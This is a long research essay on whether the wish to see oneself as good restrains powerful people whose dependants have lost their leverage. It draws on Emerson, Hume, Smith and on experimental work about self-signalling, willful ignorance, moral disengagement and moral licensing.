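# Does the wish to see oneself as good restrain the powerful once they no longer need other people?

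## What is being asked, and how can self-image be told apart from need, fear and reputation?

Most people who hold power over others want to think of themselves as good. Landowners, slaveholders, colonial officials and rich donors have described themselves as guardians of the people who depended on them, and some gave up money or advantage to live up to that description. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how much this wish can restrain people when nothing else does. The question now has practical importance because AI could come to do the work that the powerful have always needed other people to do.

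A landlord whose tenants have lost their harvest might cancel half of the twenty pounds each family owes him. He could have any of five motives, and the entry in his rent book would be the same. He may need the tenants, since nobody else will plough the land in spring. He may fear them, because families with nothing left to lose have been known to burn barns. He may want to protect his reputation among the neighbouring gentry, who would hear of it if he evicted widows. He may feel sympathy because he has seen the children. Or he may want to go on thinking of himself as a decent man, and believe that a decent man does not evict a family because of a wet summer.

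The question is about that last motive. Moral self-image is a person's own view of how good they are, while reputation is what other people think of them and the benefits or penalties that follow. The tenants are dependants, meaning that their welfare depends largely on the decisions of someone more powerful. Their leverage is whatever ability they have to reward or hurt him by working, striking, voting, fighting or leaving.

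Restraint means that the powerful give up a gain they could have taken from their dependants, or accept a loss they could have shifted onto them. This definition excludes much apparent generosity. A landlord who cancels his tenants' debt gives up nothing if they have no money and no property he could seize. He shows restraint only if he could have collected the debt, for instance by selling their cattle, and chose not to.

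### What it means to need nobody

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling people "powerful" as if power were a personal trait like height. The same man may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. Emerson treated power as a feature of a relationship and tied it to dependence. A depends on B more heavily the more A wants something that B can grant or withhold, and less heavily the more easily A can get it elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. The two quantities are equal, and the same holds in the other direction:

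P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

On this account, the tenants' leverage is the landlord's dependence on them. It falls if he stops wanting what they supply or can get it elsewhere, for example from migrant labourers or a flock of sheep that needs one shepherd. "No longer depending on others" therefore has a fairly exact meaning, which is that D(A on B) has dropped to zero, and B's leverage with it. The equations don't require B's dependence on A to fall at the same time, and here the tenants still need land.

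Emerson derived four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more balanced. The weaker side can want less, or find what it wants elsewhere. It can raise the stronger side's stake in the relationship, chiefly by giving it status. Or its members can combine, as trade unions do, so that the stronger side has no alternative to dealing with them. Combining works only while the members can withhold something the stronger side needs, so a landlord who has switched to sheep loses nothing if every ploughman in the county refuses to plough.

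The powerful may still need other people for status. Emerson's examples of what one person may need from another range from oil to "ego-support", and he noted that prestige is easy to give, though many recipients value it highly. A landlord who has no use for his tenants' labour might still want their sincere respect, which would leave them some leverage. If he cares only about the opinion of other landlords, the tenants have no leverage of their own, though they may still benefit if his peers disapprove of cruelty. So anyone who claims that the powerful will "need nobody" has to specify whether that covers approval as well as labour, taxes and soldiers, and whose approval they mean.

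### Glaucon, Hume and Smith on people who cannot hit back

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon makes the bleakest forecast, which he defends because he wants to hear Socrates refute it. He presents justice as a bargain. In his account, the best thing for anyone is to wrong others and escape punishment, and the worst is to be wronged and unable to retaliate. People who cannot get away with wronging others agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. A man strong enough to refuse the agreement would be mad to accept it.

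To support this, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring. The ring removes the risk of detection, and with it punishment and disgrace, but leaves sympathy and self-image intact, so Glaucon is predicting that neither of these would restrain anyone for long. His argument predicts the same of a ruler whose dependants have no leverage, even without a ring, since a ruler they cannot punish has little reason to hide from them.

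The story proves nothing about how people behave, but Glaucon then proposes a test that bears on the question. To learn whether a man loves justice or only its rewards, he would take the rewards away. Everyone would believe the best of men to be the worst, and the test would be whether he stayed just until he died. As Glaucon puts it, "There must be no seeming." An experimenter today would want much the same design but could not run it.

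In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, too weak in body and mind ever to make anyone feel their resentment. Nothing in his example hides how humans treat them. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not. Rules of property, he argued, exist because they are useful among people who can trouble one another, and a rule protecting these creatures would be of no use to those who had to obey it. The creatures would hold their possessions only by our permission, with "our compassion and kindness the only check" on what we did to them.

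Defenders of Hume point out that he puts the creatures outside justice but still inside morality. How much this protects them depends on how reliable kindness is, and Hume's next paragraph suggests that it is not very reliable. Europeans, he wrote, came to imagine that they stood in this position towards the "Indians", and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, read the passage charitably, as a warning that conventions made to suit the strong cannot be depended on to protect the weak, who resent their position and may be powerless to change it. Zagorac (2015) went further in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, arguing that humanity in Hume's sense extends to every being that can suffer, but that people act on it mostly within a narrow circle of family and friends, and not dependably even there. In most other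 cases, Zagorac argued, acting on it is admirable but nobody can demand it.

Self-image enters Hume's book later, when he discusses the "sensible knave" who generally keeps to the rules but cheats whenever it is safe. Hume admitted that he had no argument certain to move such a person, but he pointed out that the knave gives up "a character, with themselves at least" in exchange for trinkets. He also called the habit of reviewing one's own conduct the surest guardian of virtue. Yet his account gives dependants without leverage, like his powerless creatures, only some protection against brutality and very little against dispossession. People, he thought, rely on the approval of others to support their uncertain judgement of themselves, so a lord whose whole circle despises the creatures could easily approve of his own conduct. And if taking the creatures' goods breaks no rule of justice, a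 lord could take everything they have, avoid gratuitous cruelty, and still think himself an honest man.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith separated two desires that Hume had kept close together. People want praise, and they also want to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise whether or not it comes. The first desire concerns the judgment of actual onlookers, whom Smith called the man without, and the second concerns that of the man within, an imagined impartial spectator of one's own conduct. This report calls them reputation and moral self-image. Smith's evidence that moral self-image affects conduct on its own was the criminal who confesses though nobody suspects him, because he finds punishment easier to bear than his own view of himself.

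A later chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* applies the idea to people with no leverage. Smith imagines that an earthquake has swallowed China. A humane European would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of life, and sleep soundly, but he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the same man would recoil from sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger. Smith argued that sympathy is too weak at that distance to explain this, and that the man is restrained by love of "the grandeur, and dignity, and superiority of our own characters". His argument predicts that the wish to be good would protect even people who can offer nothing and pose no threat.

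Smith thought that the inner judge protects people whose happiness depends on our conduct, and he saw no duty to be troubled over people whom we can neither help nor hurt. Dependants are protected by definition, but the powerful person decides who counts as one, and a landlord can come to believe that the weather alone is to blame for his tenants' hunger. Smith also conceded that very few people are content with private knowledge of their own merit, and that a loud enough crowd can silence the inner judge. More hopefully, Levy and Peart (2004), in *Sympathy And Approbation In Hume And Smith*, pointed out that sympathy, for Smith, is an act of imagination, so a person can earn the approval or disapproval of people quite unlike himself. They added that only habit turns this imagining into a motive, which is less hopeful for dependants whose masters have never practised it.

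Smith himself told a much harsher story about landlords in *The Wealth of Nations*. The great medieval landlord has more produce than he can eat and nothing to buy with it, so he feeds a crowd of retainers and lets tenants farm for a token rent, and they obey him and fight for him. Then foreign trade brings goods that he can enjoy alone. For a pair of diamond buckles, or something equally useless, the lords give up what would have kept a thousand men for a year. They dismiss their retainers, clear the surplus tenants and raise the rents. Smith wrote that "All for ourselves and nothing for other people" was the maxim of the masters of mankind in every age. The remaining tenants do gain long leases, but only by bargaining. The landlord wants a higher rent than the land can yet bear, and they agree to it only in return for security of tenure.

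The two books can be reconciled, but not in a way that reassures dependants. Sacrificing a hundred million people to save a finger is obviously an injury, but a man who ends an old custom of cheap rents and free dinners may not think he is injuring anyone. If that is the right reading, self-image helps restrain the powerful from acts they already recognise as wrong, but does much less to stop them from withdrawing a benefit on which people had come to rely.

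### Three tests

These disagreements suggest that good treatment is evidence for self-image if it continues after the dependants have lost their leverage and when nobody is watching, and if it requires the powerful to give up something they would have liked to keep. The table shows what we would expect to see from each of the landlord's five motives.

| Motive | Leverage gone | Nobody watching | Kindness is costly |
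|---|---|---|---|
| Need for the tenants | Good treatment stops | Continues | Continues up to what the tenants are worth to him |
| Fear of revolt | Stops | Stops if tenants cannot tell who harmed them | Continues up to the damage he expects |
| Reputation | Continues while people who matter to him disapprove of cruelty | Stops | Continues up to what his good name is worth |
| Sympathy | Continues | Continues if he still sees or imagines the suffering | Continues as far as the feeling is strong |
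| Moral self-image | Continues | Continues | Continues unless he finds a cheaper way to think well of himself |

A case has to pass all three tests, because anonymous kindness towards workers who could strike tomorrow may be prudence, and costly kindness in front of reporters may be meant to improve a reputation. Even a case that passes all three doesn't separate sympathy from self-image, since both would remain when the other people had no leverage and nobody was watching. Smith's earthquake suggests one way to separate them, which is to look at victims too distant or too numerous to arouse much feeling. Another is to see whether people are satisfied by actions that improve their opinion of themselves but do little for anyone else, which the experiments on self-image examine directly.

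Historical cases are seldom so clear. Landlords who needed their tenants also lived among them, feared them a little and had a reputation to keep with their neighbours, so for generations four or five motives all gave them reason to treat tenants well. When the need did fall, something else usually changed with it. A rise in the price of wool makes ploughmen dispensable, but it also increases the income a landlord gives up by leaving them the land. An eviction that follows might show that his kindness had always rested on need, or only that he would now lose more money by being kind.

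The people involved are poor witnesses too. Smith observed that even the man himself may not know how far he acted from love of praise and how far from love of being praiseworthy, and that other people almost never know, so they judge his motives by whether they like him. Hume thought the evidence on benevolence and self-love so scattered and open to interpretation that the dispute would probably never end. Landlords who explained their own generosity in letters and memoirs were often trying to win a good name, and most generosity that nobody saw left no record. Quiet among dependants is also poor evidence that their masters treated them well. Emerson described how the weaker party in an unequal relationship tends to revise its own values until obedience hurts less, while the imbalance of power remains.

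Failures of restraint are easier to interpret than successes. If a landlord was proud of his kindness, stopped needing his tenants and then evicted them when he could have afforded to keep them, his self-image was not enough to protect them, whatever his other motives were. If he kept them, he may have done so out of kindness, because others were watching, or because he was not yet sure he could do without them. Laboratory experiments can remove the audience and the other side's power to refuse, but usually only a few dollars are at stake. Historical cases involve large stakes, but motives can rarely be separated in them.

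## How does the wish to see oneself as good change what people do?

People learn what kind of person they are from their own actions, and choose some actions for that reason. Economists call this self-signalling. A landlord who is unsure how much he cares about his tenants may cancel their debts partly to get evidence that he does care. If he already knew exactly how much he cared, cancelling the debts would teach him nothing about himself. *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2011) gave the idea its standard mathematical form.

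### How self-signalling works

The model depends on people having only partial access to their own motives and forgetting why they did something sooner than they forget that they did it. When tenants ask a landlord for relief, he has some sense of how far their trouble moves him. Ten years later he has forgotten the feeling, but his rent book still records that he cancelled the debt. He will then judge himself much as a stranger would, by asking what sort of man cancels a debt he could have collected.

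He can foresee this when he makes the decision. Let θ stand for how much he really cares about his tenants. In the simplest case that Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, describe, he values a high estimate of θ for its own sake. He then chooses the action *a* with the highest total of

(what he gets from *a* directly, minus its cost) + s × E(θ | a)

where E(θ | a) is the estimate of θ he will hold later, when he remembers having done *a*, and s is how much that estimate matters to him. With perfect memory of his feelings that morning, the second term would be the same whatever he did, and self-image would give him no reason to cancel anything.

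The wish to see oneself as good changes behaviour in two ways. A landlord who cares little about his tenants may still cancel their debt, because refusing would make him look like a hard man, even to himself. One who cares a good deal may cancel more than his feelings alone would prompt, to be sure he isn't like the first. The tenants gain in both cases, although this motive has little to do with them.

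The wish to see oneself as good can also work against the people who need help. Bénabou and colleagues (2024) asked German university students to click, anonymously, on the sentence "I support the destruction of the environment". The students understood that the click would send €15 to a charity for children with cancer and have no other effect. Forty per cent refused, even though clicking would have helped the children and nobody could have held it against them. The refusals are hard to explain except by how clicking would have felt to the students. People also overstate their own goodness when doing so costs them nothing. In another experiment that Bénabou and Henkel describe, people offered much more to protect endangered animals when the question was hypothetical than when they had to pay, but gave similar answers in both cases about a restaurant voucher.

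How much people learn about themselves from an action depends on what everybody else does. If every landlord in the county cancels debts after a wet harvest, a man who refuses has reason to think worse of himself, while one who cancels learns little. If they all evict, he learns almost nothing about himself by evicting too. Some evidence for this comes from a task in which people privately roll a die and report the result for money. Information about how honestly other participants had behaved changed how honestly people reported, even though nobody could check any individual's roll. Hume's worry about the lord whose whole circle despises the weak therefore applies even to a lord who cares nothing for his neighbours' approval, because he still judges his own conduct by theirs.

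### A simplified version with three numbers

The version below is this report's simplification of Bénabou and Tirole's model, which has many types of people all drawing inferences at once. Suppose a person gives up c to behave well. A good opinion of themselves is worth L, and they lose it if they behave badly without an excuse. An excuse is a belief or arrangement that lets a person act selfishly and still think well of themselves. Its drawbacks total k, which includes any money and effort it takes and any damage it fails to prevent.

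The person picks the cheapest of three options. The last two columns use L = £10 and k = £4 for a landlord deciding whether to spare a family.

| Option | Price | If c = 3 | If c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave well | c | 3 | 6 |
| Behave badly with no excuse | L | 10 | 10 |
| Behave badly with an excuse | k | 4 | 4 |

Behaving well beats open selfishness when c is no more than L, and it beats excused selfishness when c is no more than k. It has to beat both, so the person behaves well only if

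c ≤ min(L, k)

with ties going to good behaviour. When sparing the family costs £3, the landlord spares them. When it costs £6 he finds an excuse for £4 and evicts them, although he would have paid the £6 if he had had no excuse, because his self-image is worth £10 to him. Doubling L to 20 changes neither decision. Doubling k to 8 saves the family in both cases.

The three numbers leave out reputation and sympathy. Sympathy is easy to add because it lowers the net cost of behaving well. If the family's relief is worth £3 to the landlord, the £6 sacrifice costs him only £3 on balance, so he makes it.

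### Choosing not to know

The best-known test of whether people look for excuses uses the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money and the other cannot refuse, so the recipient has no leverage. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave dictators a choice between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. When the dictators could see that the recipient would get $1 under A and $5 under B, 74% chose B.

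Other dictators saw only their own payoffs. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the ones above or the reverse, with $5 under A and $1 under B, and the dictator could find out which by clicking a button for free. Even so, 44% did not click, and 87% of them took the $6. Anyone who really thinks it worth giving up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more should always click, so people in the first version would evidently have preferred to avoid much of the generosity they showed.

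The original samples were small, with 32 dictators facing the button and 19 facing the open choice, but later studies have found much the same. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) pooled 14 studies with 3,332 participants and found that 45% stayed ignorant, with rates in single studies ranging from 16% to 73%. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a larger meta-analysis covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40% avoided the information. Among people who were told the consequences, 55% chose the generous option, compared with 39% of those who had to ask.

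Some of these people may not have been paying attention. But Linh Vu, writing about the meta-analysis for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, noted that participants who clicked to get the information were 7 percentage points more generous than people who got it without asking. This suggests that less generous people had chosen not to find out. The evidence is suggestive at most, because careful readers may also happen to be kinder.

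Exley and Kessler (2023) tested the point more directly. They changed the game only by giving the dictator's own payoff to a third person, so that choosing A was no longer a sign of selfishness. Fewer people avoided the information, but many still did. Exley and Kessler concluded that self-image accounts for between 19% and 34% of the avoidance. Since 62% to 73% of their participants stayed ignorant in the ordinary game, roughly one participant in eight to one in four avoided the information to keep a good opinion of themselves. That is well below the headline figure of 40%, but still a lot of people for a decision about one dollar.

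In a later experiment, even the experimenter could not tell who had made which choice, and 53% still avoided the information. Fear of the experimenter's opinion therefore does not seem to explain the avoidance.

Other experiments come close to measuring k. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022) gave people an envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to charity or nothing. People could open it before choosing between donating the contents and taking about $2.50 for themselves. Slightly under half left it shut when opening was free, and about 70% did when opening it cost ten cents. When leaving it shut cost ten cents, about 30% still did so, which suggests that some people will pay to remain ignorant, though many will not pay much.

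How the choice is presented matters more than ten cents does. Grossman (2014) found that ignorance fell when people had to state whether they wanted to know, and almost disappeared when they had to click *not* to know. An excuse seems to work best when the person barely notices choosing it. Grossman and Hua warn that this doesn't always hold, since one experiment found plenty of ignorance even when people had to choose it actively. They also list unexplained null results, including studies with Norwegian participants and some involving donations or trust.

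People who decline to look still learn something about themselves, so declining lowers their self-image in Grossman and Van der Weele's (2017) model. But for fairly ungenerous people, it does so less than knowingly taking the money would. They accept a small, certain loss of self-image to avoid having to choose between generosity and open selfishness. In the three-number version, that loss is part of k.

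### Paying to leave

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let people avoid deciding how much to share. Each dictator, who had $10 to divide with a recipient, could instead take $9 and leave. The recipient then got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. About a third of dictators took the $9. Preferences about the money alone can't explain this, because a selfish person would do better to stay and keep all $10, and a generous person would do better to stay and share.

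The dictators who gave up a dollar to leave the game seem to have been paying for an excuse, but it is less clear whether they wanted to protect the recipient's opinion of them or their own. Dana and colleagues also ran a private version, in which the recipient would never hear of the game even if the dictator stayed, and any gift would arrive mixed in with other pay. Almost nobody paid to leave that version. This suggests that the dictators who left the original game cared mainly about what the recipient would think, so their choice is evidence about reputation more than about self-image. Bénabou and Henkel think both probably mattered, since people may also find it easier to forget that they left a game than that they kept the money.

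A fundraising experiment by Adena and Huck (2020) separates the two motives better. An opera house asked people who were booking tickets online to donate to disadvantaged schoolchildren. In one group, customers who did not donate had to tick either "No, thank you" or "I have donated already" before they could continue. In another, they could continue without ticking a box, and donations were significantly lower. The opera house knew who had given in both groups, so the boxes made no difference to anyone's reputation with it. But they removed the chance to pass over the request without refusing it. Some customers in the second group may have missed the request, and the comparison cannot separate them from those who preferred not to notice it.

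### Cheating a little

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely (2008) made a similar claim about honesty, which they called self-concept maintenance. They argued that people cheat for gain, but only as much as they can while still seeing themselves as honest. In terms of the three numbers, k is small for a small lie and grows with the size of the lie, so people tell small lies.

In their most famous experiment, 229 participants searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10. Two participants, chosen at random, would get $10 for each grid they had solved. Some participants tore out their worksheets and reported their own scores, so they could lie without being caught. Of these, those who had first listed ten books they read at school claimed 4.22 grids on average, against about 3.1 for people who handed in their worksheets. Those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed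 2.77, which suggests that thinking briefly about morality stopped the cheating.

The result did not replicate. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a procedure the original researchers had approved (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). In the 19 laboratories that qualified for the main analysis, with 4,674 participants, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed on average 0.11 more grids than people who had listed books, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. None of the 19 found a statistically reliable effect in the original direction, and the results were no different in the more religious samples.

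Participants also hardly cheated, so a reminder could not have reduced cheating by much. Those who had listed books and could lie claimed to have solved only 0.15 more grids than those who could not lie, compared with 1.16 more in the original experiment. Verschuere and colleagues therefore removed the best-known support for self-concept maintenance but did not quite refute the theory, which applies only when people are tempted to cheat.

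Better evidence for limited cheating comes from the die-rolling task. In the version by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), people rolled a die in private, and their pay rose with the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody could catch a liar, but the experimenters could compare the group's reports with what a fair die would produce. They estimated that 39% of people reported honestly and 22% lied for the maximum. The rest seem to have lied by less than they could have. A meta-analysis of 90 experiments in 47 countries found that people on average gave up 38% of the largest possible payment by not lying.

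A purely selfish person would always claim a five, and a person with a fixed rule against lying would always report the true number. Mazar and colleagues described the people in between. Some of them may have claimed a four because it would look less suspicious to the experimenter than a five, even though nobody could prove a lie. These lies take money from a research budget, so they are weak evidence of how people treat someone who will go hungry as a result.

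### Bandura's list of excuses

The psychologist Albert Bandura came at the same problem from the other end, by studying how ordinary people manage to take part in atrocities, crimes and corporate wrongdoing. His answer was that they rarely give up their moral standards. They keep the standards and switch off the self-condemnation that would normally follow from breaking them, a process he called moral disengagement. He distinguished eight ways of doing it, and a landlord who is clearing tenants off his land could use any of them:

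- Moral justification: larger farms will feed more people, so the clearance serves the common good.
- Euphemistic labelling: he is "consolidating the holdings" and has never evicted anyone.
- Advantageous comparison: the next estate burned the roofs over people's heads, and he gave a month's notice.
- Displacement of responsibility: his creditors insisted on it.
- Diffusion of responsibility: the steward drew up the list, the lawyer prepared the papers and the bailiff knocked on the doors.
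- Disregarding or distorting the consequences: he assumes the families found work in town, and has never asked.
- Dehumanisation: people like that don't feel hardship as his own family would.
- Attribution of blame: they should have put something by in the good years.

Experiments support some of these better than others. Hamman and colleagues (2010) let dictators hand their decision to an agent. The dictators looked for agents with a record of favouring them, recipients ended up with much less, and the dictators reported feeling less responsible for the result. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues (2024) studied how people distort consequences by having them invest in risky projects. When other people would bear part of any loss, investors rated the project as more likely to succeed, even though they had seen the same evidence. They also invested more, and the researchers attributed about a third of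 the increase to this convenient optimism.

The evidence that people blame others to justify their own selfishness is weaker. Di Tella and colleagues (2015) reported that people who could gain more by treating another player selfishly were more likely to believe that player had been selfish first, but most follow-up studies did not find this effect. That may only be because a short game between strangers gives people little to blame each other for.

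People can find an excuse for selfishness even in simple arithmetic. Exley and Kessler (2024) found that people made few mistakes in simple sums when the answer decided which of two charities would benefit, but many more when a mistake would move money from a charity to themselves. People may also use a past good deed as an excuse, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

### Why a stronger wish to be good may not help

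One objection to the condition c ≤ min(L, k) is that L and k may not be independent. A landlord who cares a lot about being good might examine his excuses harder than his neighbours do, so that every increase in L would bring an increase in k. Adam Smith's man who wants to deserve praise, whether or not he gets it, would presumably behave this way. He would want to know where the families went, because he would not value a good opinion of himself that he didn't deserve.

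Some people probably do try to guard against their own self-deception. In an experiment by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), people who were about to advise others on a product could look first at either its quality or the commission they would earn. Half chose to see the quality first, which made it harder to talk themselves into a biased recommendation. The other half looked at the commission first and gave more self-serving advice.

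But caring about being good does not reliably lead to this kind of scrutiny. In a second experiment by Bosch-Rosa and colleagues, in which other people shared both the gains and the losses, the investors who distorted their beliefs were the ones who had earlier given money away in a dictator game. That makes sense if L drives the search for excuses, since a person who doesn't mind being selfish doesn't need one. Feiler (2014) likewise found that people who chose generously when they had to know the consequences often preferred not to know them when they had the option. A strong wish to *think* oneself good gives a person more reason both to behave well and to find an excuse, and the person does whichever is easier.

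The measures that made people behave better mostly worked by changing k. Grossman made people click to stay ignorant, and the opera house made customers tick "No, thank you" to decline. Falk (2021) offered people money to give someone else a painful electric shock, and fewer accepted when they saw themselves in a mirror or live video while deciding. In each case, someone else had made the choice harder to overlook.

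A landlord usually controls the situations in which he makes his choices. He appoints the steward, decides which reports to read and need never ride past the empty cottages, so his excuses may cost him very little, while the land he would gain is worth a great deal. If the excuses cost him £4, he will give up at most £4 for his tenants to protect his self-image, whether he values it at £10 or £10,000, because he can protect it with the excuses instead.

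## Does doing good give people permission to do harm?

In moral licensing, people behave worse after a good deed, as if the deed had earned them permission. A past good deed may be the easiest excuse for harm, because the person has already done it. A landlord who built a school for his tenants' children last year can think of it while he signs this year's evictions, and decide that he can't be a hard man. If the effect is strong, doing good makes it easier to do harm later, and the wish to be good protects dependants much less than it seems to.

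The school could reassure the landlord about himself, even if nobody else knew about it. Or it could reassure him that his neighbours will judge the evictions less harshly because they remember the school. Psychologists have mostly assumed that the effect comes from moral self-image, as in the first case, rather than from reputation.

### Monin and Miller's experiments

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) began this research with three experiments on Princeton students. In the first, some students judged five sexist statements that were easy to reject because they were about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart. Others judged the same statements about "some women", and a third group saw no statements. The students then read about a cement company that needed someone to bargain with building contractors, and rated whether the job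 suited a man or a woman better, on a scale where 4 meant neither and 7 meant a man. Men who had judged the "most women" statements averaged 5.1, against 4.4 for men who had judged the "some women" statements and 4.6 for men who had seen none. Women's answers hardly differed between groups. A further group of men, who read the statements without a chance to reject them, showed no such effect.

In the second experiment, students first picked the best of five applicants for a consulting job. The outstanding applicant was a white man for some students, and a white woman or a Black man for the others. Students who had been able to choose the woman or the Black man later leaned further towards a man for the cement job, or towards a white recruit for a police force with racist officers (4.8, against 4.4 for the other students). Choosing the strongest candidate requires no sacrifice and is poor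 evidence of an open mind, so the students seem to have needed very little to feel licensed to favour a man or a white recruit.

The third experiment tried to separate the two routes. Some students made both choices for the same experimenter. Others made the second choice for a different experimenter, who they believed would never see their first answer, so it could not improve his opinion of them. Both groups favoured a white police recruit about equally (4.9 with one experimenter and 4.8 with two), while students with no credentials averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. But only 30 students took part, about ten in each group.

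These experiments also may not have measured licensing. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) contains the expert reviews of a plan to repeat the second experiment. One reviewer, Ethan Meyers, objected that the original experiment never tested whether a good first choice changed how people interpreted the second choice, which is how moral credentials are supposed to work.

### How the estimates shrank

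Researchers measure licensing by dividing the difference between two groups' average behaviour by the spread among individuals. The result is called *d*, or *g* after a small correction. A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 comparisons found an effect of 0.31. If people who had just done a good deed were paired at random with people who had not, the person who had done the good deed would behave worse in about 59 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if the deed had no effect.

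Larger replications found weaker licensing effects or none. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated a well-known study in which people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity. The original had 14 to 17 people in each group. The three replications had 105, 150 and 940 participants in total, and none found licensing. A project across many laboratories did reproduce Monin and Miller's first result with more than 3,000 people, but the effect size was 0.15 instead of the original 0.87. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 Americans. They found almost no effect in the police scenario and the reverse of licensing in the cement scenario.

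Publication bias probably explains part of the decline. Small studies that find nothing tend to stay unpublished, so the average of the published ones is too high. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways. They estimated what a perfectly precise study would find, based on how results change as studies become more precise, and got −0.05, which means no licensing. They also estimated how much more likely a significant result is to be published, and adjusting for that gave 0.18. They suspected that the first figure was too low and the second too high.

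### Harm after kindness, and kindness after harm

An average over all these experiments may hide differences between kinds of behaviour. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) separated experiments where the second act was harmful, such as cheating, from those where it was helpful, such as giving to charity. They also pooled experiments that began with a bad deed, to see whether people made up for it afterwards, which psychologists call moral compensation. In the table, a positive number means that people behaved worse after a good deed or better after a bad one.

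| First act | Second act on offer | Average effect (*g*) | After correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Harmful | 0.25 | −0.04 or 0.00 |
| Good | Helpful | 0.03 | not calculated |
| Bad | Harmful | −0.02 | not calculated |
| Bad | Helpful | 0.27 | −0.01 or 0.12 |

The second row excludes experiments on a sales technique called foot-in-the-door, in which someone asks for a small favour and then a larger one. Those experiments found the opposite of licensing, and the effect (0.44) was larger than any in the table. For example, people who had agreed to help publicise a blood drive were more willing to give blood. Doing one good deed can therefore make people more likely to do another, at least when someone asks them to.

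Before correction, the results in the first row suggest that people who have done good become readier to cause harm but no less generous, which would be bad for dependants. The corrections remove the effect. Ferguson and colleagues advise against treating the corrected figures as the true ones, because these methods can overcorrect when studies are small and varied. They still expect the true effect to be smaller than 0.25.

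The last two rows are relevant to gifts made from guilt. People who had done something bad were more helpful afterwards, but they were no less likely to do further harm. The help did not have to go to the person they had wronged. In one early experiment, people who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more willing to volunteer for an environmental campaign. People compensated about as much when the good deed was unrelated to the bad one as when it was related, and about as much for failing to help as for actively doing harm. A guilty employer might therefore endow a library and leave wages where they are, as critics suspected the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie of doing. The evidence for compensation is a little better than for licensing, but the effect may also vanish after correction, and only 18 of the 132 results involved a harmful second act.

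### What happens when nobody is watching

Some experiments find licensing and others find none. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, suspected that the difference depended on whether participants were being observed. They gathered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and classified them by whether anyone could see what the participants did. The conditions ranged from giving answers directly to an experimenter, or knowing that someone would see them, to being alone in a laboratory or online.

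Licensing was much stronger when other people were watching. The effect size was 0.65 for observed participants, 0.27 when others were in the room but not watching directly, and 0.13 for participants nobody observed. After correction for publication bias, the estimates were 0.51 for observed participants and −0.01 for unobserved ones. In the comparison of pairs used above, the corrected estimates correspond to about 64 out of 100 with an audience and 50 without one.

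This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that licensing works mainly through self-image. If a good deed excuses later bad behavior by reassuring people about their own character, it should do so even when they are alone. A good reputation, however, is useful only around other people. Rotella and colleagues suggest that earning a good reputation takes more effort than keeping one, since observers are more forgiving of people who have already impressed them, so those people can relax a little without losing it. The lack of an audience might also explain some of the failed replications, because researchers had moved many experiments online, where participants feel less watched.

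The result for observed participants comes from only 11 comparisons with 546 people, and after correction the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from zero to 0.79. The comparison is also correlational. The original researchers chose whether to watch their participants, so the observed experiments may have differed in other ways. Observation still mattered when Rotella and colleagues controlled for publication status and whether an experiment took place online, but other differences could still explain the result.

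They call the evidence on self-image inconclusive. Few of the experiments set out to test it, and people may not think about their own character after a good deed unless something prompts them to. More direct comparisons give conflicting results. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments in which the same audience saw both acts and those in which each act had a separate audience. If licensing depended on reputation, it should be weaker with separate audiences, because a reputation earned with one person should be little use with another. But in one experiment that varied privacy, licensing appeared only when both acts were public, and in another it appeared only when the second act was private.

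### Private conscience

If licensing does work through reputation, the landlord's school leads his neighbours to judge him less harshly, but he is no easier on himself. His tenants lose some of the protection that the neighbours' disapproval gave them and keep whatever protection his conscience gave them. The good deed lowers *k*, the cost of an excuse, for looking decent to others, but leaves it about the same for feeling decent.

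A licensing effect of zero in private has two possible explanations, and only the first is reassuring. These experiments compare people who have just done something good with people who haven't, and in private the two groups behaved about equally well. This could be because everyone kept to a private standard that a good deed couldn't weaken. It could also be because nobody was holding back in private to begin with, so a good deed couldn't make them feel any freer to misbehave.

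To tell these apart, researchers have to look at how well people behave when alone, not only at the difference between the groups. Some self-signalling experiments did this, including the one in which German students anonymously refused to click on a sentence about the environment. These experiments suggest that self-image affects private behaviour, at least when little money is at stake.

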